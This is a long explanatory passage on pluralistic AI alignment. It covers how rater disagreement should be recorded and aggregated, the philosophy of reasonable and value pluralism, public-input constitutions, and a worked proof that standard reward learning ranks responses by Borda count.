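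Neither paper gives enough support for the claim that pluralism is an end in itself. The fact that many societies value pluralism doesn't establish this, and other societies don't value it. Xu and colleagues mostly appeal to consequences, such as the influence of language models on political beliefs and their possible effects on polarisation and public trust. These are good reasons to preserve variation, but they show only that it is valuable as a means. If careful discussion led all five raters to the same view of the video-game prompt, it is hard to see what would have been lost. A more modest claim, that people are owed an accurate record of their judgment, still holds in this example and is reason enough to reject majority labels that don't disclose disagreement.

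An accurate record of disagreement still doesn't determine what a system should do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system that tries to respect several conflicting values must still choose one policy when it acts, whether by weighting the values, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a human.

Xu and colleagues respond with the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions. Later lawyers can use the dissent, and the losing side can see that the court heard its argument. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for outputs that satisfy both sides. If one rater wants a response that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, a single response can do both. Similarly, a response to the video-game prompt might help with the story while leaving out anything useful to a real insurgent, though it wouldn't satisfy a rater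 who objects to the theme itself.

Giving each user a model that shares their opinions would avoid the choice in some cases. But as Fleisig and colleagues point out, it would also support misinformation that a user already believes, so a developer would still need to decide where personalisation should stop.

### Pluralism without relativism

The moral argument for keeping dissenting labels appeals to reasonable disagreement, a term that covers several distinct ideas. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, argued that free societies produce lasting disagreement among reasonable people because evidence is mixed, concepts are vague and people draw on different lives. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some real values, such as liberty and equality, conflict with each other and that no common scale ranks them. Critics often confuse these ideas with the claim that every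 opinion is as good as any other.

| Idea | What it claims | Applied to the video-game prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of disagreement | People give different answers. | Three raters preferred the answer and two the refusal. |
| Reasonable pluralism (Rawls) | Careful, fair-minded people will go on disagreeing about some questions. | Both groups may have judged well, even if one is wrong. |
| Value pluralism (Berlin) | Some real goods conflict, with no common scale to rank them. | Creative freedom and caution about political violence both matter, and either response gives something up. |
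| Relativism | A judgment is correct only relative to a standpoint, and no neutral standpoint exists. | Each response is right by one group's standards, and there is no further question of which is right. |

None of these follows from the one above it. People disagree about the shape of the earth, but that disagreement is not reasonable pluralism. Five value pluralists could all prefer the refusal while regretting the loss of the other good. Researchers still conflate these ideas. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) defines pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then adds that it recognises values as "culturally relative". Berlin's claim doesn't require that, since liberty and equality could conflict in the same way in every culture. Mazzocchi (2022) draws a similar distinction in *Valuing Epistemic Heritage without Embracing Relativism*, endorsing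 a broad pluralism about ways of knowing without basing it on relativism.

Relativism is also hard to state consistently. Philosophers often define it by two commitments: that incompatible views can be equally valid, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge between them. But calling the views equally valid seems to judge them from such a standpoint. Pérez Navarro (2022) argues in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?* that the two commitments conflict.

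The charge that perspectivists are relativists is partly fair. Aroyo and Welty wrote that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. Valette objects that this mistakes sincerity for truth, and that the idea of many equal truths has fed post-truth politics. He argues that when a rater sincerely finds a joke harmless, we learn something about the rater but don't yet know whether the joke is harmless.

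Valette is right about the slogan, but a perspectivist can accept his distinction and still keep the dissenting labels. "Two of five raters preferred a refusal" is an ordinary fact, whatever one thinks about ethics. Aroyo and Welty's theory of truth is a poor defence of dissenters anyway, because if truth is close to consensus, someone who departs from the consensus is probably wrong.

Perspectivism needs to assume only that careful people can reach different answers to some ethical questions and that nobody has a method that should convince all of them. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can accept this, much as a juror can believe there is a fact about the defendant's guilt and still respect jurors who voted the other way. Sirotkina describes strong perspectivism as assuming that "correctness is group-relative", which is more than perspectivism needs. She also notes that strong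 perspectivists do not deny that factual tasks have right answers.

### A floor that overrides preferences

Some dissenting labels are ignorant or bigoted, and a developer who keeps every label keeps those too. Valette criticizes perspectivism for making discrimination visible and measurable rather than fighting it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that training on average preferences smooths over "legitimate differences" between people, but this objection leaves open which differences are legitimate.

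Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, answer that no preference can override three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model should be as competent as possible without violating them, so it can draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If no response satisfies the constraints, it should refuse. Within them, Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism in style, convention and what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, such as economic growth against conservation.

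They support the floor with surveys of what people believe. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and large majorities in many countries reject same-sex relationships. They argue that models that faithfully represented these populations would endorse what AI companies publicly condemn. Some of their figures are weaker evidence, such as the 68% of Europeans they report agreeing that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People can agree with that statement and still disapprove of the practice.

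Kazeev and Phan treat a disagreement as a legitimate tradeoff, rather than a violation, if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and a model could adopt either side while staying accurate, competent, honest and lawful. The video-game prompt easily meets this test because no benchmark settles it, while a request for help bribing an official fails.

The floor works poorly for the cases that motivate the paper. Kazeev and Phan write that views on gender roles don't belong in the floor because such views have no external benchmark. By their own test, that makes those views candidates for legitimate tradeoffs. A model could tell users that wives should obey their husbands without getting a fact wrong, misreporting its own beliefs or breaking a law. The requirement that laws apply impersonally might exclude caste segregation, and evidence of harm to children counts against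 corporal punishment. But contempt for a group need not involve a false statement or a crime. Ruling it out requires a moral principle, such as the equal standing of persons, and the floor doesn't contain one.

Perspectivists also object that a supposedly neutral standard reflects the social position of the people who set it. Arzberger and colleagues made this criticism of the ideal of a "view from nowhere" before Kazeev and Phan wrote. Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy is judged against reality and competence by outcomes, so neither depends on a population's preferences.

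The reply works well for plain facts and less well for competence. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which score matters depends on what information a mission needs. Social outcomes leave even more room for choice. Kazeev and Phan accept that one could score advice about education by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they treat the choice among contested goals as a legitimate tradeoff. Part of the floor therefore depends on the kind of judgment it is meant to constrain.

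A developer can keep dissenting labels and still enforce a floor on what a model does, because the labels only record what people think. For example, the developer can store a rater's view that a slur is harmless, use it to measure how common that view is, and still train the model not to use the slur. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) interprets Berlin, Rawls and the philosopher Bernard Williams as agreeing that genuine value conflicts should stay visible in deliberation. That is a reason to keep dissenting labels on record, but it doesn't entitle anyone to have a model act on them.

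### Tests for legitimate dissent

Fleisig and colleagues observe that perspectivists usually don't say which disagreements are acceptable. In their example, a rater might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The acceptable labels are less obvious for hate speech, and researchers have proposed several ways to decide which to accept.

Aroyo and Welty marked workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The test protects a minority large enough to appear in the data, but bigots who agree with one another will also pass. It can also penalise members of smaller minorities. For example, a certain insult might be recognisable only to members of a community making up 1% of the population. If one of 30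 randomly chosen raters belongs to that community, there is a 75% chance that none of the other 29 does, in which case the one person who understands the insult will look like a bad worker.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answer when they see an item again. This catches careless clicking without comparing anyone to the majority, but it misses a stable prejudice or a misunderstanding that the rater repeats.

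Xu and colleagues count a label as an error if the rater chose it for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. This seems the right kind of test, because raters can choose the same label for very different reasons. One rater may call a joke about immigrants harmless out of contempt for immigrants, and another because immigrants in her family tell it. But Xu and colleagues don't list contempt as an invalid reason, and a developer who adds it has made a moral judgment. The test also requires knowing raters' reasons, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and raters' own explanations.

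Rawls's idea of reasonableness suggests a principle for judging raters' reasons. A reasonable person offers others terms of cooperation that they could accept as free and equal citizens. This principle would exclude a label that depends on some people counting for less, however many raters share it. It would protect the labels of the two raters who wanted the chatbot to refuse, since a worry about political violence doesn't depend on anyone counting for less. It comes closer than the external benchmark to explaining what is wrong with bigotry. But it is openly a liberal principle, so many of the people whose labels it excludes will reject it. Raters can also give a respectable reason in place of their real one.

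The tests detect different failures, so a developer would have to combine them. Repeated items can find carelessness, and outside evidence can correct factual mistakes. The developer must then make a moral judgment about which reasons to exclude, and should write it down, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend for any limit on acceptable disagreement. The excluded labels should stay in the dataset with a note of why they don't count, in case the judgment was wrong. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset that lacks such notes. Its makers cautiously put species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class but didn't record which ones, so users can't tell them from species known to be poisonous.

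## The case for choosing the aggregation rule openly

Even if a developer keeps every dissenting label, most users will get the same model, so some rule has to turn the raters' conflicting answers into a single way of behaving. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose this rule deliberately. They recommend drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. They point out that standard reward learning already applies such a rule, but opaquely. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the same complaint about machine learning generally, from auctions to chatbots.

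The change to training could be small. In one of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals, a jury instead of a single rater ranks the responses to each prompt. The developer merges the jury's rankings using a rule it has named, then trains the reward model on the result as usual.

Developers could avoid some of these decisions by training separate models for different groups. But a government may need one system for all its citizens, as Conitzer and colleagues note, and people within each group will still disagree.

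### Why there is no neutral default

Suppose 23 raters rank three responses to the video-game prompt: a full answer, a refusal, and a partial answer that helps with the story but leaves out anything useful to a real insurgent. The numbers come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
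| 4 | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
| 4 | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer |
| 4 | Partial answer | Full answer | Refusal |
| 2 | Partial answer | Refusal | Full answer |

The Borda count, which standard reward learning approximates, gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second. The partial answer wins with 25 points, against 24 for the refusal and 20 for the full answer. Instant runoff eliminates the partial answer, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those raters' second choices. The full answer then beats the refusal 12 to 11.

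A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the responses two at a time. The full answer beats the refusal 12 to 11, the refusal beats the partial answer 13 to 10, and the partial answer beats the full answer 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and the refusal comes first. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each of the three rules.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule removes the difficulty. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place it higher. The group's order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions, which is a rule that follows one particular person's preferences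 and ignores everyone else's.

Most voting rules violate the last condition. In the example, the Borda count ranks the partial answer ahead of the refusal and puts the full answer last. If the developer removes the full answer, the refusal beats the partial answer 13 to 10. So whoever picks the responses that raters compare can change the result without changing any votes.

A reward model gives each response one score, and scores can't form a cycle, so any scores it learns here will contradict at least one of the three majorities. This happens even though majority voting meets Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, which may make it look like the natural choice for preference comparisons.

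The theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally good, and it applies only to rankings. Raters could also report how strongly they feel, but the developer would then have to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 means the same as another's.

### Three roles for raters

The appropriate aggregation rule depends on why the developer consults raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles they can have, and each calls for a different procedure. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not they know more than the developer.

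| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers and with each other | A yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, is this harmful? | Measure agreement among raters | A yes or no is usually enough |
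| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's views | Would the community find this offensive? | Avoid both tests, since people may really differ | Keep the percentage |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both tests, for the same reason | Majority rule is a starting point, but the choice needs a moral defence |

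Suppose two of five raters judge the full answer to the video-game prompt harmful and three do not. If the raters' role is extension, their vote is only a guess about what the designers think. Designers who consider the answer harmful can overrule the three, and they can drop raters who keep disagreeing with them.

If the raters are judging a question of fact, such as whether the answer would help someone plan real violence, their reliability matters. Suppose "harmful" and "not harmful" start out equally likely, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. A three-to-two vote for "not harmful" then makes that label 80% likely to be correct, the same as if one rater had chosen it alone. If one of the two who voted "harmful" studies political violence and is right 95% of the time, "harmful" becomes the more likely label, at 54%.

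When the same vote is used to estimate a community's views, the estimate is that 40% of people find the answer harmful, and neither side has made an error. But five people are too few for a good estimate. If 60% of the community found the answer harmful, a random sample of five would still contain two or fewer people who did about 32% of the time.

If the raters have the authority to decide, the three in the majority settle the matter under majority rule. The developer must let the model give the answer, even if its own staff think the answer is harmful. If the panel had required a two-thirds majority to allow disputed content, the same three-to-two vote would have blocked it. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority decisions when they vote on many questions and sometimes win. This applies to the two dissenters only if they sometimes win on political prompts.

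Raters may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement among raters is often low.

Coyne would use different procedures for different questions: mainly extension for a chatbot's tone, factual evidence for medication doses, community evidence for offensiveness, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. But someone has to sort the questions first, and people can disagree about how. Coyne's example of a political controversy is who won the 2020 US election, which has a factual answer. A representative panel could vote for a model to withhold that answer.

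### Raters are not an electorate

The public has not authorised the people who label data to decide anything. Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no authority, but argues that a group can acquire some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. The contractors behind InstructGPT met neither condition, since OpenAI screened them partly for agreement with its researchers and said it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. A company that did this and then credited the result to the public would keep control while appearing to hand over responsibility, which Coyne compares to "agency laundering".

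Coyne argues that a company can be bound by people it pays, since governments create independent agencies that can even supervise the government. The comparison is weak because a law can protect an agency, whereas a developer can usually dissolve a panel whose decision it dislikes. Representative sampling also requires choosing which population to represent, and a panel of Americans has no obvious standing to decide what a chatbot tells users in Kenya.

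Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected by a system elect representatives. They leave open whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply to AI, since some raters have more experience than others.

### What public input has changed

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the shares of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

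$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of it supports a statement that only 60% of the other group supports. Overall support is 83%, but the statement scores 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) and is excluded. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86) and is included.

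*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula does give a smaller group some power to block the larger one, but only if the software identifies it as a group. A minority scattered across both groups doesn't get this protection. Rules that divide the groups also tend to drop out, so the constitution provides less guidance on the questions people dispute most.

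Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse. These results suggest that public input need not make a model less capable, but the researchers did not directly measure how closely the model followed the participants' rules.

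OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to change the Model Spec, the document the company was already using to set out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several contested prompts. A model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate people's agreement with the Spec, because the model had already trained on data related to human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

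OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief secondary account, lists a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience and a deferred decision on erotica for adults. Despite substantial support among participants, OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk that it would be used to target individuals on a large scale.

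Participants had ranked responses to one prompt at a time, so OpenAI had fair reason to think they might not have considered mass persuasion. If the participants had held authority in Coyne's sense, the company would have explained the concern and asked them again. Instead, it treated their rankings as evidence about public opinion, made the decision through internal review, and did not check its final proposals with them.

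In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released criteria that the same participants had written and rated. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should avoid moral commentary under one criterion and point out drawbacks for women under another. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views.

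They also published their scoring rule for the full version, which multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as an equally rated one with a single rater, so the lone rater has eight times as much influence as each of the 16. This may give lone raters too much influence, but because the formula is public, critics can object and propose another.

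### Negotiated norms instead of combined preferences

Better sampling doesn't help if the question shouldn't be decided by majority opinion. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. That doesn't settle whether the model would be fair to authors. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, the majority label will be "harmless". Coyne's treatment of offensiveness has the same problem, because an accurate report of community standards would repeat whatever the community overlooks.

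A developer who chooses the rule openly can choose something other than majority rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, recruiting the people a harm would affect most, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. These ways of combining judgments also need defending. The last would let one person block an answer that everyone else found valuable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a procedure for reaching decisions is different from a standard of what is right, so a developer can follow a vote without treating the result as moral truth.

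Their deeper objection is to making combined preferences the goal of training. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility $U$ for an outcome $x$ must be a weighted sum of theirs, where $w_i$ is the weight given to person $i$'s utility $U_i$:

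$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often can't rank two options even for themselves, and that comparing one person's utility with another's requires a further moral argument. The formula also doesn't specify the weights, and Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer the people an AI system affects to negotiate norms suited to the system's job, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. People who would never agree on a scale for ranking all outcomes might agree on a few such norms. If they can't, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using norms those people would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. Where the harm could be serious, they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

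Hypothetical agreement gives a developer a lot of discretion, because somebody has to judge what people would have accepted. Real negotiation lets people hear each other's reasons and propose new options. The five raters might settle on the partial answer after talking, even though nobody had offered it to them. But if one still objected to the game's theme, they would need a rule for whether four out of five is enough.

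## The voting rule inside standard reward learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward learning follows the Borda count under ideal conditions. The result comes from the Bradley–Terry loss, so it holds whatever the developer intended.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Siththaranjan and colleagues start from hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The reward model receives the video-game prompt and a response, but not whether the rater fears political violence. Hidden context can also be the criterion a rater had in mind, a passing mistake or even the day of the week. Because the model has none of this information, it has to give each response a single score for all contexts.

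Take one prompt with $M$ possible responses, and let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$. The average win rate of $a$ is the average of $p(a,b)$ over all the other responses. The theorem is that if the scores $r$ minimise the loss, then

$$r_a > r_b \iff \text{the average win rate of } a \text{ is higher than that of } b$$

Ranking responses by average win rate is the same as ranking them by Borda points. The theorem makes three assumptions:

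- The developer has unlimited comparisons, so the recorded shares equal the true ones.
- Every pair of responses comes up equally often.
- The reward model can give each response any score without affecting the score of another response.

Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that results follow the formula, so that each player has a true strength. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected these ratings to voting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is the earlier statement closest to the modern theorem, which Siththaranjan and colleagues restated for RLHF.

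### Why scores follow the Borda order

Write $\sigma(x)$ for $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of $x$. With unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons, the loss is proportional to

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\, \log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to the score of one response, $r_a$. Each rival $b$ contributes two terms that contain $r_a$, one for the raters who prefer $a$ and one for the raters who prefer $b$. Their derivatives add up to $\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)$, the predicted share of raters who prefer $a$ minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences sum to zero:

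$$\sum_{b \neq a} \left[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p(a,b)\right] = 0$$

Moving the actual shares to one side and dividing by the number of rivals gives

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

So each response's actual average win rate equals the average win rate the model predicts for it. The model can be wrong about every pair as long as its errors for each response cancel out.

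It remains to show that a higher win rate means a higher score. Count a comparison of each response with itself as half a win. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, this adds the same amount to the actual and predicted totals. Every response now faces the same $M$ opponents, so the predicted total for $a$ is $f(r_a)$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma(t - r_b)$$

This function is the same for all responses and always rises with $t$, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate.

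The loss has no minimum if, for example, all raters prefer one response to every other, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a minimum without changing the Borda order.

### Five raters and three responses

Suppose our five raters compare three responses to the video-game prompt. Response A is the full answer, B is a polite refusal, and C is a refusal with a lecture. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

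| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (polite refusal) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (refusal with lecture) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Reward learning gives B the highest score, although 60% of the raters prefer A to B. If we set C's score to 0, solving the equations gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model then predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel, so the average predicted share preferring A is 60%, as the proof requires.

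B scores higher than A only because C is among the sampled responses. Every rater prefers B, the polite refusal, to C, the lecture, but not every rater prefers A to C. If the developer never samples C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

How often C appears also matters. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which some responses are more common than others, provided that both responses in each pair are random draws from the same distribution. A response's win rate is then its chance of beating another random draw. If A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A language model usually generates the responses that raters compare, so the mix of responses it produces can affect the vote. For example, if a model often lectures users, its polite refusals will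 have a higher win rate.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) reproduced this reversal in a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They simulated raters with the same pattern of rankings, but over colours. Three-fifths ranked blue first, then red, then green, and two-fifths ranked red first, then green, then blue. After standard RLHF on 2,048 comparisons, the model named red almost every time it had to pick a favourite colour. When the researchers left green out, it named blue almost every time. The experiment used one prompt, three one-word answers and raters who never made mistakes. It is good evidence that the reversal happens in actual training, but it doesn't show how common such reversals are in real preference data.

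### Majority labels change the rule

If developers reduce each pair to a majority label before they fit the reward model, each $p(a,b)$ becomes 0 or 1. A response's average win rate then depends only on how many pairwise contests it wins, and Halpern and colleagues identify ranking by that number as the Copeland rule.

In our example, A beats B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to zero. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first. A response that wins all its contests is a Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule always puts it first. The Borda count may not, because it also depends on the margins. Under Copeland, B's unanimous win over C counts the same as A's narrow win over B.

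| What the developer trains on | What the scores follow | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels for all three pairs | Average win rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| The majority label for each pair | Contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| All labels, but without C | Average win rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | A |

Taking majority labels may look like routine data cleaning, but here it changes which response the model learns to give.

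Collecting only one label per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities, and favours the Condorcet winner, if a single evaluator labels each pair. The recorded majority for each pair is then just that evaluator's label. The guarantee can only apply to the recorded labels, because one random label is not reliable evidence of what most raters think.

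Pooled comparisons also limit which rules a developer can choose. Suppose one rater ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. In a second group, one rater ranks them A, B, C and the other C, B, A. Every pair of responses ties one to one in both groups, so the pooled comparisons are identical. But A is nobody's first choice in the first group and one rater's first choice in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to show that, among rules that award points by rank position, a developer can apply only Borda to pooled comparisons. Copeland is also possible because it requires only the result of each pairwise contest. A rule that counts first choices, such as instant runoff, requires raters' full rankings.

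### From a narrow lead to one answer for everyone

Policy training can enlarge even a tiny difference in scores. Suppose 51% of raters prefer answering the video-game prompt and 49% prefer refusing. The fitted scores differ by $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or 0.04. In the idealised case, how often the trained model answers then depends on $\beta$, which is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker, and on how often the starting model answered:

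| $\beta$ | If the starting model answers 50% of the time | If the starting model answers 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 10 | 60% | 14% |
| 100 | 98% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the policy always gives the higher-scoring response. A strong penalty prevents this by keeping the policy close to the starting model, which may not resemble the raters. The policy matches the 51–49 split at $\beta = 1$ only because the starting model was evenly divided. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the penalty leaves developers with a compromise between a pretrained model, which has no guarantee of alignment, and a model that always gives the response with the highest win rate.

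Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a near-tie like this to criticise unpenalised RLHF because the policy fails to represent almost half of the raters and a small change in raters' opinions can reverse it. If two raters in every hundred switched from answering to refusing, the split would become 49–51. With $\beta = 100$, a model that started out equally likely to answer or refuse would go from answering 98% of the time to 2%.

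Such weak penalties occur in experiments. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, tried penalties equivalent to a $\beta$ of 10, 100 and 1,000 when training a small language model. They selected 1,000 because it did best in comparisons with the starting model's responses. Training stops before the policy reaches its ideal form, so the percentages above are not predictions for that model. Exact ties can also produce a single answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated three equal groups whose rankings gave red, green and blue the same average win rate, and their RLHF model ended up naming green every time.

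If users are divided in the same way as raters, always answering gives 51% of users the response they prefer. Answering at random 51% of the time and refusing otherwise would do so for about 50% (0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002). Always answering also means that the 49% who prefer a refusal never get one. A developer may still want the model to be consistent, but a 51–49 vote is a weak reason to pick one response over the other.

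### Borda and average benefit

A response can also win the vote while doing less good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

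Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes. Mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of them by 1 unit and increases the benefit to each low-income customer by 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But only 20% of customers prefer the response that mentions the grant, so it scores 1.39 lower than the response that omits it.

Recruiting more low-income customers would not necessarily fix this. If they made up 40% of the raters, mentioning the grant would have an average benefit of 7.4 units and would still lose 60% to 40%. The comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. The chatbot also lacks income data. If it knew each student's income, it could mention the grant only to those who qualify.

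Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the two measures differ. Average utility is the mean benefit of a response across people. The Borda count first replaces each benefit with its percentile among the available responses for that person, then averages the percentiles. Under the Borda count, a person's top-ranked response counts the same whether it would change their life or they only mildly prefer it. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage, since a system that gives extreme preferences their full weight may be dangerous if one fanatical rater could outweigh thousands of others.

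#### When the two agree

The Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order if each individual's utility for a response differs from the average only by random noise, a condition that resembles the noise view. The noise must be independent for each response and come from the same distribution, and small differences in noise must be possible. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. A response with higher average utility then wins more than half of its direct comparisons with a response whose average is lower. It also has at least as good a chance as the other response against any third response, so its Borda score is higher.

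Standard reward learning recovers the right order if raters agree about what is good and make similar errors about every response. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because the benefit of mentioning the grant varies widely with income, while the benefit of other content presumably varies less. Responses that divide people are likely to fail it in the same way, so the guarantee is least reliable for the prompts where disagreement matters most.

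Reward learning can fail to rank the response with the highest average benefit first, even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The average benefits are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in all three pairs. But reward learning ranks B first because its average win rate is 0.65, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.25 for C.

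#### Why comparisons cannot recover average utility

The comparisons may not contain enough information to show which response is better on average, so a better algorithm would not solve the problem. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B averages 1 and is better than A. In another population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so B averages −1 and is worse than A. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B. An algorithm that receives only comparisons must return the same ranking for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them, even with unlimited data.

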